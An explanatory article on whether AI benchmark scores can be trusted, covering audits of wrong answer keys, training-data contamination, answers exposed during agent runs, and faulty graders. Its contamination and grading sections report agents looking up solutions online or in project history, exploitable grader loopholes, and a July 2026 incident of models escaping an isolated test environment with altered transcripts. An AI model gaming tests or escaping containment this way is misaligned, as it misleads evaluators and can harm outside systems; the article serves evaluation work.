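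The tool's developers tested it on 50 bioinformatics tasks that experts had reviewed. The experts had revised 17 of the tasks to fix 24 issues. Five language models together identified 20 of these issues exactly, while the best single model identified 13. The models also found that one reference solution dropped two samples from the data, which the instructions did not mention and the experts had not recorded as a problem.

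Running all five models on the 50 tasks cost $14.38, or about 29 cents per task. Reviewing the results is likely to cost more, because the models produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates. The developers took under an hour to sort the 272 findings that didn't match an expert revision. That is at most 13 seconds each, which is enough to discard obvious noise but not to settle a dispute about statistical methods. An auditor can reduce the workload by keeping only issues that at least three of the five models identify, but that would have found just 11 of the 24.

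*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar approach on a much larger scale. In its system, Auto Benchmark Audit, one agent downloads a benchmark's files and organizes them by task. A second agent inspects each task with command-line tools and must cite the files that support its findings. It rates how serious a fault is by judging whether most of five hypothetical experienced developers, given the instructions, could reliably produce a solution that the tests accept. A clear but very difficult task counts as sound.

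The system audited 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major issues in 25.7 percent of them and only minor issues in another 15.1 percent. The rate of major issues was about 13 percent in math and 42 percent in both medicine and safety. In Humanity's Last Exam, the system reported major issues in 137 of 500 sampled questions, or 27 percent. The repair by human experts suggested a similar share of wrong questions and answer keys.

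The overall figure is less certain. Wang and colleagues manually checked 56 of the major findings and confirmed 73 percent fully, or 91 percent counting partial matches. All 56 came from 12 prominent benchmarks, so precision could differ on the other 156 benchmarks. The total also depends on which benchmarks they included. In PrefCleanBench, a benchmark about cleaning preference data, 115 of 116 tasks had major issues. These probably come from a single design decision that affects every task, or from the auditor misinterpreting the benchmark, rather than from 115 separate mistakes.

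To find out how much the system misses, Wang and colleagues compared its findings with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had made independently. They divided the repairs into 21 issues, and the system found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches. For this comparison, the auditor could also read records of earlier agent runs. These records reveal some faults that the files don't, such as a missing program that stops every agent. On eight benchmarks, access to the records raised the share of tasks found to have major issues by an average of 8.5 percentage points.

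Findings are harder to review when the review requires a physician. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) audited MedCalc-Bench, which asks models to calculate medical scores from patient notes. Its developers had used GPT-4 to extract the relevant facts from each note and a program to compute the answer. Some of the resulting errors were obvious on inspection. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently confused hemoglobin with albumin and recorded a physically impossible value.

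Ye and colleagues worked in three phases to save the physicians' time. First, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received each note, question, answer key and record of how the key was derived. It checked every item five times and flagged 279 of the 1,047 test items at least four times. A physician reviewed seven of these and agreed with Gemini's criticism of each. In the second phase, Gemini calculated the answers again without seeing the old keys, and could decline to answer if the note lacked the necessary information. By this measure, at least 27 percent of the original keys were wrong or belonged to questions with no computable answer.

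In the third phase, physicians worked out the answers to 50 of the most disputed items. They agreed with the new answer 37 times and with the original key 10 times. This shows that the new answers were usually better when they differed widely from the original key. It doesn't give an error rate for the whole benchmark, because the items were chosen for their large disagreements. A single physician reviewed each item, so some of the remaining disagreements may be the physician's mistake.

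### Errors that models share

As with the FrontierMath audit, all these methods can miss a wrong key if models make the same mistake as its author.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes a check of every label in RVL-CDIP, a dataset of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies. The task is to sort the pages into 16 categories, such as letters, memos and invoices. Seven student volunteers spent about two years checking the labels against written criteria, and the project lead then reviewed every label that they had rejected or weren't sure about. About 10.5 percent of all the labels were wrong. In the test set of 40,000 pages, 11.8 percent were wrong or uncertain.

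Larson and Leach compared this with confident learning, the technique that Northcutt and colleagues used. A model learns from the dataset's own labels, and the software flags pages where the model confidently predicts a different label. Across eleven models, the software estimated that 2.0 to 6.0 percent of the test labels were wrong. It flagged only 10.5 to 22.8 percent of the labels that people had found to be wrong or uncertain, with a precision of 40 to 57 percent.

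The models missed errors because the mislabeling follows a pattern. Nearly a third of the pages labeled as letters had the wrong label, and most of those that belonged in another category were memos. The training pages contain the same mistake, so a model learns to label such memos as letters and confidently predicts the same wrong labels in the test set. More accurate models can learn the mistake better. The most accurate of the eleven models gave the lowest estimate of the error rate, 2.0 percent, and found the smallest share of the errors.

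An extreme example is a placeholder page with the words "image not available online." The dataset usually labels it as an advertisement, although it fits none of the 16 categories. The test set has 54 of these pages, 11 of them with other labels. Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one classified all 54 pages as advertisements. Looking for disagreements between predictions and labels would therefore find at most the 11 pages with other labels, and the predicted label for those pages would also be wrong.

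The error count depends partly on Larson and Leach's own category definitions, because RVL-CDIP came without any. Someone who distinguished letters from memos differently would count fewer errors. About half of the errors were also pages that fit no category, so a model can't correct them by choosing a different category. But even on pages with a clear correct category, confident learning did almost as badly, finding 11 to 26 percent of the errors.

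Language models that have never seen a benchmark's labels can't learn its conventions in this way, so they may find more of its errors. But they learn from much of the same text, so they can share misconceptions. Voting among copies of one model offers little protection against this. In the MedCalc audit, physicians rejected 13 of the 50 new answers, even though most or all of the five copies of Gemini had agreed on each one.

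High precision doesn't rule out this problem. Suppose 60 items in a 1,000-item benchmark have wrong keys that differ from strong models' answers. An audit flags 60 items, and reviewers confirm that 50 of them have wrong keys. The audit's precision is 83 percent, and it has also found 83 percent of the errors. Now suppose another 240 items have wrong keys that match the models' answers. The audit flags the same 60 items, so its precision is still 83 percent, but it has found only 50 of 300 errors, or 17 percent. Reviewers who check only the flagged items would see the same results in both cases.

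The same calculation works for Land and Bikel's results. Their method flagged about 700 items that GPT-5.4 considered mislabeled or subjective. But 3 percent of the roughly 18,300 unflagged items is another 550, so the method found only a little more than half of such items. Errors that both the method and GPT-5.4 missed would lower this share further.

The simplest remedy is to have people review a random sample of the unflagged items as well. In the invented benchmark, a sample of 100 would contain about one defective item in the first situation and about 27 in the second. Sampling can give a close estimate, as it did for RVL-CDIP. Larson and Leach first checked a sample of 16,000 training pages and estimated that 9.8 percent had a wrong label or more than one valid category. A later review of all 320,000 training pages found 10.5 percent.

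## Whether the answers were available beforehand

Even with sound questions and correct answer keys, scores can be misleading if the system had access to the answers. The items or their answers may be in the model's training data. If a dataset has its own training and test splits, the training split may contain near copies of test items. The system may also find an answer during the test, in a leftover file or on the web.

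### OpenAI's probe of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on real bug fixes in public Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its repair. The bug reports and fixes are also public, so companies that train models on public code can easily include them in the training data.

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own models, for example when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one of these tasks, from Django, a framework for building websites. The hidden tests required a new parameter called "edit_only," which the task description didn't explicitly ask for, so a programmer with only the description would have had to guess the name. GPT-5.2's reasoning included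 the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2.

A model that passes an impossible or almost impossible item has probably seen the answer. Passing an ordinary item is much weaker evidence that it has.

OpenAI then tested what GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview had memorized about the tasks, using an older OpenAI model, GPT-5, to question them. For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, the description, the original human-written fix and the hidden tests, and had 15 turns to question the other model. It could change the instructions and questions, write the opening words of the other model's reply, and adapt its strategy to earlier replies.

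After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task had appeared and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong." Only new information counted because GPT-5 knew the answer and could give it away. For each "strong" rating, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI staff also reviewed the examples the company published.

All three models could reproduce the original fix or details of the task text for some tasks. Claude quoted a code comment word for word, along with the lines that the fix had removed. Gemini received only a task's ID and produced the exact new rule for checking usernames. GPT-5.2's example is a little weaker because part of its answer, stopping early when there is no username, follows directly from the hint it was given, which mentioned that something "shouldn't make a database query when username is None." But GPT-5.2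 also named the right function and included a check for a missing password, neither of which was in the hint.

OpenAI doesn't give the share of tasks with strong contamination. The models may also have seen the fixes in later versions of Django rather than in the benchmark itself. The same probe found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind, where no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

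### How much recall raises a score

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured how often models recall material from SWE-bench Verified. Experts revealed each task description to a model piece by piece, without the code, and noted any correct details the model added. Every model showed signs of leakage on more than 65 percent of the tasks. That figure includes cases where the model only named an affected file or function, which familiarity with the project might explain. For more than 18 percent of the tasks, the model recalled parts of the fix or the hidden tests.

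Neither figure is an estimate of how much the score rose. If a share *c* of the items is contaminated, and the model would have solved a share *a* of those anyway, contamination can add at most

*c*(1 − *a*)

to the score. With *c* at 18 percent and *a* at 70 percent, the limit is 5.4 points. With *c* at 65 percent, it is 19.5 points. The true effect is smaller if the model doesn't remember enough to pass.

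Chen and colleagues estimated the effect by disguising the projects. They reworded the descriptions, renamed files and functions, and reordered or rewrote some of the code without changing what it did. Pass rates fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points for the three models tested on all 500 tasks. A fourth model's pass rate fell by 14.4 points, but it was tested on 300 tasks with especially strong signs of leakage. Rewording the descriptions had little effect, while renaming alone lowered pass rates by 6.0 to 7.4 points.

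Unfamiliar names could also make code harder to understand. To check this, the researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks that were newer than the model. It solved 19 of them (17.27 percent) both with and without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise didn't make the tasks much harder, but the test was small. If the score had dropped by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved only four or five fewer tasks, a difference that chance could hide. The disguise also removes the benefit of knowing a popular project well, which a model can have without having seen the answer.

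Failing to get a model to recall an item doesn't show that the item was absent from its training data. A different prompt might have worked, or the model may have learned something useful from the item without being able to repeat it. OpenAI compares the second case to students who see an exam early and do better even if they don't memorize the answers.

### Other tests for leaked items

The most direct test is to search the training data for the items, usually by looking for long runs of identical words. A match proves the text was there. But AI companies rarely publish their training data, and *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that this kind of search misses reworded items. Reworded items can matter just as much. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on reworded test items raised a fairly small model's performance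 to the level of GPT-4.

Researchers who don't have the training data can search the web for the test questions instead. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) reports contamination rates of 1 to 47 percent for six multiple-choice benchmarks checked this way. Models generally did much better on the contaminated items in the ARC and HellaSwag benchmarks, but contamination made little difference on MMLU.

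Other tests look for knowledge that skill alone would not give a model, such as the order of a benchmark's questions, which is usually arbitrary. A model that has not seen the benchmark has a 1 in 100 chance of assigning a higher probability to the original order than to each of 99 random ones. A positive result is therefore strong evidence that the model saw the benchmark's file, but the test misses questions that the model saw separately or reworded.

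A model that can fill in a hidden wrong option on a multiple-choice question may also have seen the question before, because knowing the subject is enough to work out the right answer but not the exact wording of a wrong one. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a study in which some commercial models correctly guessed wrong options that the researchers had hidden.

Similarly, a model may agree unusually often with wrong answer keys. In Land and Bikel's audit, one reward model (a model that scores other models' responses) agreed with 78 percent of the keys that the audit had identified as wrong, compared with 38 percent for similar models. The gap helps rule out mistakes common to such models as the explanation. This model's training data included 40 million comparisons from public datasets, which may have contained the test items. Its developers may also have tuned it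 too closely to this type of benchmark, and the results can't distinguish the two explanations. For a whole benchmark, a score above the estimated ceiling is a similar warning sign.

Some benchmark developers include a canary string, a unique piece of text, in their benchmark's files so that AI companies can find the files and remove them from training data. If a model can reproduce the string, it was almost certainly trained on a page that contained it, though not necessarily on the test items. If it can't, it may still have been trained on copies of the items without the string.

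An evaluator can also compare a model's scores on public items with its scores on private or newly written ones. This is the most direct way to estimate how much contamination raised the score, but it only works if the two sets are equally difficult. It also needs many items. With 200 items in each set, a difference between 80 and 75 percent could easily be due to chance.

Another way to check for contamination is to compare a model's scores by date. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) automatically builds questions from facts that changed at known times and groups them into two-month intervals before and after the model's training data ends. A sudden drop in scores at the cutoff suggests contamination, while a gradual decline may mean that newer questions are harder. The test also relies on the company's stated cutoff date, which outsiders usually can't verify.

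None of these tests is enough to rule out contamination. *Why machines will still not rule the world* cites a review of 55 studies, which found that no detection method worked consistently across types of contamination, levels of access to the model and stages of training.

### Duplicates in RVL-CDIP

Duplicates between training and test data are easier to measure because both sets are available. Larson and Leach looked for them in RVL-CDIP, the dataset of scanned pages from tobacco lawsuits. For each of the 40,000 test pages, software selected the ten most similar training pages, then compared their images and text more closely. It found a duplicate or near-duplicate for 35.2 percent of the test pages.

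The count includes different documents that share a template, such as one purchase form filled out for two orders. Larson and Leach count these because the task is to recognize the type of document, which depends mostly on layout. The rate was 82 percent for specifications and 2 percent for file folders. The rate is a lower bound, since the software missed about one in six of the matching pairs that the researchers identified by hand.

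Someone has to find and remove the duplicates, because dividing the pages differently wouldn't help. The validation split, a third set of pages for checking models during training, has almost the same rate of duplicates (35.4 percent), so they are probably spread throughout the collection.

The effect on scores was much smaller than 35 points. After Larson and Leach corrected the labels and retrained the models, accuracy was 0.9 to 3.1 points lower on pages without a known duplicate than on all pages. LayoutLMv3, the most accurate model, scored 96.6 percent on pages without duplicates and 97.5 percent overall, which implies about 99 percent on the duplicated pages. Duplicates could add little to its score because it classified most pages correctly without their help.

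Larson and Leach checked whether pages without duplicates are simply harder by testing models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP. The models that classified page images did about as well or better on those pages, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the drop. The result is less clear for text, since two of the four large language models lost 1 to 2 points on those pages.

### Answers within reach during the test

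An agent with tools may find an answer during the test, even if the item is newer than the model. CAISI, the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, calls this solution contamination. In Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 found solutions posted online. Agents also found an answer accidentally left in a configuration file. In SWE-bench Verified, o3 downloaded a newer version of the software it was supposed to repair.

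Such cases were rare in CAISI's older logs. Hamin and Edelman report that agents succeeded this way in at least 0.3 percent of the Cybench logs and 0.1 percent of the SWE-bench Verified logs. They call these figures lower bounds because the software that searched the logs could have missed cases.

Later studies found larger effects. According to *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), the public version of SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended, includes each project's later history, so an agent could look up the fix with an ordinary command. Removing this history lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.5 to 50.6 percent, while several other models' scores barely changed. GPT-5.4 opened the fix in 5.3 percent of the tasks but lost only 3.3 points without the history, so it would probably have solved some of those tasks anyway.

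The effect also depends on the instructions. When researchers told the model Qwen3.6 27B to inspect the project history, it scored 17 points higher than it did with the later history removed.

A benchmark can still expose answers if only some of its projects are cleaned. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found that the setup program for a multilingual version of SWE-bench removed later commit history only from Python projects. After the researchers removed it from the other projects, none of the eight models they tested scored higher, and Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 points.

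Agents that search the web are harder to assess, because they are supposed to look things up. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on six medical benchmarks. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, web search raised one agent's accuracy from 72 to 87 percent. The agent found pages with the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions, but legitimate medical sources could also have contributed to the gain. The researchers estimate that leaked material inflated performance by up to 4 percent across the benchmarks.

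### Private sets, fresh items and isolated environments

Each of the main remedies works against only some kinds of contamination:

| Remedy | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Training on the items, as long as they stay secret | The model may know the sources behind the items |
| Fresh items | Training on items written after the model's data ends | The items become old, and agents may find the answers online |
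| Isolated environment | Looking up answers on the web | Answers may be in local files or in the model's memory |

Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private medical test based on published case reports. A model may have memorized the cases even if it was never trained on the questions. Questions about events after the model's training avoid this problem, though they may still follow familiar patterns. A model can do well on newly written word problems but fail when the names and numbers are changed or an irrelevant detail is added.

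The remedies also have drawbacks. As with FrontierMath, keeping items private makes it harder for outsiders to find errors. Fresh items must be written continually, and each new set may be small or differ in difficulty from the last. An isolated environment can block legitimate tools. CAISI gave agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified so they could install necessary software, though installing it beforehand would remove that reason for access.

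Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, models in a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their isolated environment and into outside computer systems. Angulo and colleagues note that accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key. Some of the models' transcripts had also changed, so evaluators need to monitor the environment from outside as well as read the transcripts.

For a model that only answers questions, private items written after its training data ends offer the best protection. Testing an agent also requires clean files and restricted network access, and someone has to check these for every run, because a benchmark's developers can't guarantee how others will set it up. Evaluators seldom report such checks in full. Angulo and colleagues reviewed 38 documents with evaluation results, and only 5 percent fully described their controls against training on the items. They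 propose a standard disclosure form that lets evaluators answer "unknown", since outside evaluators usually can't inspect a model's training data.

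## Whether automatic tests and answer matching grade correctly

A score can be wrong because of the grader, even if the questions are sound and the answers stayed secret. Many evaluations use a deterministic grader, which applies a fixed rule and so gives the same response the same verdict every time. The rule may compare the response with an answer key, run tests on code, or check the final state of a database. Anthropic recommends deterministic graders where possible and lists speed, low cost and easy debugging among their strengths. But a fixed rule can give the same wrong verdict every time, as with the password tests that accept a single space.

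### Matching text and numbers

The strictest matching rule accepts a response only if it is identical to the answer key, so it rejects "Paris, France" when the key is "Paris". *Grading the Grader* (Zheng and Hsu, 2026) describes a set of data-science benchmarks whose default grader treats "0.2" and "0.20" as different answers.

Accepting any response that contains the key solves this problem but lets bad answers pass. If the key is "Paris", "It isn't Paris" would pass, and so would a list of every capital in Europe. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the keys for 2 percent of the airline tasks and 3.6 percent of the retail tasks are pieces of text from the database. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent could pass these tasks by printing the whole database.

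Zhu and colleagues found grading faults in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks in a web browser. Its text matching checks only whether the response contains the expected answer, so an agent gets credit even if it adds irrelevant information. On tasks with no valid answer, WebArena uses a language model as the judge, which accepted empty replies. They estimate that WebArena overstates agents' performance by 1.4 to 5.2 percent.

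A grader can accept any number within a set distance of the key. The "96.12" that a grader rejected on CORE-Bench differs from the key by about 0.005 percent, so a very small tolerance would have accepted it. But a tolerance that suits one item may not suit another. A tolerance of 2 percent is reasonable for many measurements, but it would also accept 101 for a count of 100, or 1990 for the year 2026.

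Before a grader can compare numbers, it has to find the answer in the response. Zheng and Hsu studied this problem with LAMBDA, a data-analysis agent, on 153 questions that each had one numerical answer. LAMBDA's responses include code, tables and suggestions for next steps, so they contain many numbers besides the answer. A person read every transcript and judged 72 of the answers correct. Zheng and Hsu then compared these judgments with three graders:

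| Grader | Correct answers accepted (of 72) | Wrong answers accepted (of 81) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, using the last number in the response | 19 | 0 |
| Strict, using keywords to find the answer | 62 | 0 |
| Lenient | 70 | 0 |

Both strict graders use a 2 percent tolerance. The second looks for the passage that shares the most words with the question or contains a phrase such as "the answer is." If the strict grader rejects an answer, the lenient grader has a language model read the full response, pick out the intended answer and compare it with the key, using a 3 percent tolerance.

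LAMBDA's true score was 47 percent, but it would score 12, 41 or 46 percent, depending on the grader. Most of the difference comes from how the grader finds the answer.

The zeros in the last column are based on 81 wrong answers, so the true false-acceptance rate could still be almost 4 percent. The human reviewer used the same 3 percent tolerance as the lenient grader, so the comparison couldn't show that this tolerance was too generous. Only one person did the labeling, and that person could see the automatic grades. The keyword-based grader keeps up to three numbers and uses whichever is closest to the answer key, which could give an agent three guesses.

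Clear instructions about the answer format helped as much as better parsing. On 98 of the 153 tasks, LAMBDA's response had no clear answer, so the researchers' software asked it for only a single number. Without these requests, the keyword-based grader would have accepted only 17 of the 72 correct answers, and the lenient one only 25. Even the language model couldn't find an answer in most of the first responses. An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by stating the required format in the original question.

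### Random inputs and end states

Many programs can solve the same task correctly, so comparing a program's text with a reference solution makes little sense. One alternative is fuzz testing, which runs the program and the reference solution on many automatically generated inputs and compares their outputs. This works only if the inputs expose the program's mistakes. For example, the function ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If every generated input is negative, a program that always returns zero passes.

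KernelBench, which tests how well models write kernels (small programs that run on graphics processors), has a less obvious version of this fault. The grader varied the numbers in the input arrays but not the arrays' shapes or their layout in memory, so a kernel could pass even if it failed on other shapes. Zhu and colleagues re-examined a set of published kernels and found that the benchmark had overstated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points. These kernels came from an automated search for faster code. Such a search may favor kernels that skip necessary work, so the error could be smaller for models that write a kernel only once.

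For tasks such as booking a flight, the grader usually compares the final state of the environment with the expected one. It should also check that the agent didn't change anything it wasn't supposed to. Otherwise, an agent could make the right booking, delete another customer's, and pass.

The expected state can also be too narrow. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking item in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. That failure was fair if the item is meant to test compliance with the policy as the airline intended it, but not if it is meant to test service to the customer. Anthropic also advises against grading the exact sequence of steps, because agents often find valid approaches that the designers didn't expect.

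A rule can also become wrong after its developers have checked it. OSWorld tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, some on live websites, and its grader finds the relevant parts of a page by labels in the page's code. After several websites changed, 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section no longer worked. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one leading agent's score there by 28 percentage points. That is probably close to the largest possible effect, because 13 tasks are 28 percent of the section and the agent would have had to complete all of them to lose that much.

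### The tests in SWE-bench Verified

Coding benchmarks usually rely on unit tests, which check whether particular parts of a program behave as expected. SWE-bench Verified has two sets of tests for each bug. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that one set fails on the original code and passes after the fix. The other passes before and after the fix, and checks that a repair hasn't broken anything else. A model's repair must pass both sets.

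The project's developers wrote the tests to check one human-written fix, which was part of the same change to the project, so the tests may fail another fix that works just as well. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove problems with tests like these by having three software experts review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench. This review produced the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

In February 2026, OpenAI published a second audit, covering the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4 percent). In 49 of those, the tests required code details that a correct repair didn't need. In 26, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention. The other seven had miscellaneous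 faults.

The task pylint-4551, for example, has overly strict tests. It concerns a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. A user had asked for the diagrams to include type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The developers' fix added a function called "get_annotation," which the hidden tests import by name but the task description never mentions. If a repair produces the right diagrams but uses another name, the import fails and the test program stops before it checks any diagrams.

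The tests for the task sympy-18199 check real features that an agent could have added if asked, but the task description leaves some of them out. The task concerns a function in a math library that finds whole numbers *x* for which *xⁿ* leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. The description reports that the function misses the answer *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. The original change to the library also resolved two other reports, and the tests cover all three. Models often made the requested fix but failed the tests for the other two.

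The 59.4 percent applies only to the audited tasks. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4 percent of all 500, but that is the overall rate only if the 362 tasks OpenAI didn't audit have no faults. Those tasks are less likely to have overly strict tests, because o3 passed them consistently, although it may have remembered some of the original fixes. Their tests could easily be too weak, since a weak test makes a task easier to pass. Auditing the tasks that a model fails is therefore much better at finding false rejections than false acceptances.

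### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that led the company to withdraw its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro later in 2026. The audit covered the 731 public tasks, on which the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected the project files, ran tests and studied failed attempts, several times for each task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. In the other review, five experienced engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's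 tasks are broken.

It divided the faults into four types:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require details of the code that the instructions don't specify | Lowers it |
| Underspecified instructions | The instructions leave out a requirement that the tests enforce and an agent couldn't reasonably infer | Lowers it |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature | Raises it |
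| Misleading instructions | The instructions suggest the wrong behavior or contradict the tests | Lowers it |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a coding task from the software behind an online library catalog. The instructions asked for one space, but the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

Both reviews found serious faults in the benchmark, but they differed somewhat on which ones. When the agent-assisted review assigned a type of fault, the engineers' judgments overlapped with it 74 percent of the time. "Not broken" wasn't the most common human label on any of the 286 tasks, yet the engineers' count of broken tasks excludes 37 of them. The engineers also rated severity, so these 37 may have only minor faults, but OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy.

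The largest disagreement was about low-coverage tests. The engineers considered them the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), compared with 4.1 percent (about 30) in the agent-assisted review. Even the higher figure may be too low, because both reviews covered only tasks that the filter had flagged. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which would help it find tests that are too strict, but a test that is too weak passes faulty attempts and leaves no failure to investigate.

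An earlier audit, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, examined a random sample of 100 tasks instead, with help from Claude. It appeared the day after OpenAI first recommended the benchmark. Lenient tests were among the most common problems it found. One task asked for a change to the forum software NodeBB so that people could register with an invitation and no email address. Both tests still supplied an email address, so a change that continued to require one would pass. The post doesn't describe human review like that in OpenAI's audit, but its random sample could include weak tests that nobody had reason to suspect.

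Another of its examples produces both kinds of grading error. The program flipt has an operator that should return "true" if a value is *not* in a list. The original developers mistakenly made it do the opposite and later corrected it, but SWE-Bench Pro uses the tests from before the correction. One test applies the operator to 3 and a list that contains 5, 3.14159 and 4. The right answer is "true," but the test requires "false," so it fails a correct program and passes one with the original bug.

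A commenter on the post reported an audit of the full benchmark in which 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly strict tests. The commenter had raised this in the benchmark's online repository and received no reply. The estimate is fairly close to those from OpenAI's two reviews, which are about 23 and 25 percent excluding low-coverage tests.

### When following the instructions lowers the score

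Instructions and graders also contradict each other in some benchmarks that experts write specifically for AI. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before an agent's chance of success falls to 50 percent. According to Anthropic, METR found that several of its tasks told agents to reach a certain score, but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it. An agent told to reach 90, for example, would fail if it stopped at exactly 90. Models such as Claude lost credit for following the instructions, while models that ignored the stated goal and kept going did better.

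This fault is worse than one that lowers every score equally, because it can favor the model that follows instructions less carefully. Repeated runs wouldn't reveal it, and the reference solution would pass as long as it exceeded the threshold.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a larger revision of the same set of tasks. METR removed 15 of the 170 original tasks and changed the definitions of another 40, almost a third in total. It updated only the estimates of human working time for 13 more. METR usually removed or redefined tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or agents could pass them by cheating. It doesn't say how many tasks had each problem.

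### Faulty code that passes

Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis that found incorrect repairs also passed the tests on 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 5.2 percent. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the original benchmark, it was 7.7 percent. These shares are small, but leading systems often have similar scores, and Zhu and colleagues report that the errors made 24 percent of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

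Code can also pass good tests and still be of little use to the project's developers. For METR's *Research Update*, researchers gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the developers' own tests 38 percent of the time. The researchers then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and concluded that the projects could not have accepted any of them without more work.

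Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so this is a small sample. In one of the four, the main function was missing or incorrect, which is a clear false acceptance. The other three did what the task asked but had problems such as missing documentation or too few new tests. Passing them was correct if the score is supposed to measure the share of bugs that an agent can fix, but not if it is supposed to measure the share of work that a developer could use immediately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also an old model, and the result may not apply to newer ones.

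### Testing the grader

The examples above suggest testing a grader before using it, by giving it responses whose quality is already known and checking whether it marks them correctly. These must include at least a known correct solution, a correct solution that works differently, and a deliberately wrong one.

Most developers already try the first kind. Running the reference solution shows that someone can pass the item, and running it several times shows whether the tests give consistent results. But the reference solution passes in all of these cases:

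| Item or benchmark | A response that reveals the fault | What the grader does |
|---|---|---|
| pylint-4551 | A correct repair without a function called "get_annotation" | Rejects it |
| sympy-18199 | A correct repair of the one problem in the description | Rejects it |
| METR's threshold tasks | A solution that reaches exactly the stated score | Rejects it |
| NodeBB | A repair that still requires an email address | Accepts it |
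| KernelBench | A kernel that works for only one array shape | Accepts it |

Ideally, someone who has read only the instructions writes the alternative solution. Someone who has seen the reference solution or the tests may choose the same function name or data format without noticing that the instructions never mention it. For questions with short answers, it's enough to write the key in several equivalent ways, such as 0.5, 0.50 and 1/2.

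A useful way to create wrong solutions is to take a correct one and make it violate one requirement at a time. Each version should fail. Other good wrong solutions to try are a program that always returns the same value and a response that lists every plausible answer.

The company Cognition used this approach for FrontierCode, a benchmark of 150 coding tasks written by people who maintain open-source projects. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, explain that each task's author had to imitate a lazy or malicious programmer and try to pass with a wrong or incomplete solution. The author then wrote a valid solution that differed from the reference solution. If this valid solution failed, the grading was too rigid. Cognition's own AI agent also looked for ways to cheat. Because FrontierCode gives partial credit, authors wrote four more solutions of varying quality to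 check that the scores spread out as intended.

Some FrontierCode tasks use a language model to adapt the tests to the agent's code before running them, to avoid rejecting a repair over a function name, as in pylint-4551. But the language model could change a test so much that it no longer catches a real mistake, so the deliberately wrong solutions have to go through the adapted tests too.

Cognition claims an 81 percent reduction in errors, but its announcement defines the figure in two ways: as a reduction in false acceptances compared with SWE-Bench Pro, and as a reduction in all grading errors compared with other leading benchmarks. The figure is also the company's assessment of its own product. Authors spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours in total. Writing one alternative solution and a few wrong ones for an existing item should take much less time.

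Prepared solutions only reveal the faults that someone thought to test for, so evaluators should also read some of the real responses. They should sample failures to look for correct work that the grader rejected, and passes to look for wrong work that it accepted. They should draw these samples separately, because if a system scores 90 percent, a random sample of 50 responses will contain only about five failures.

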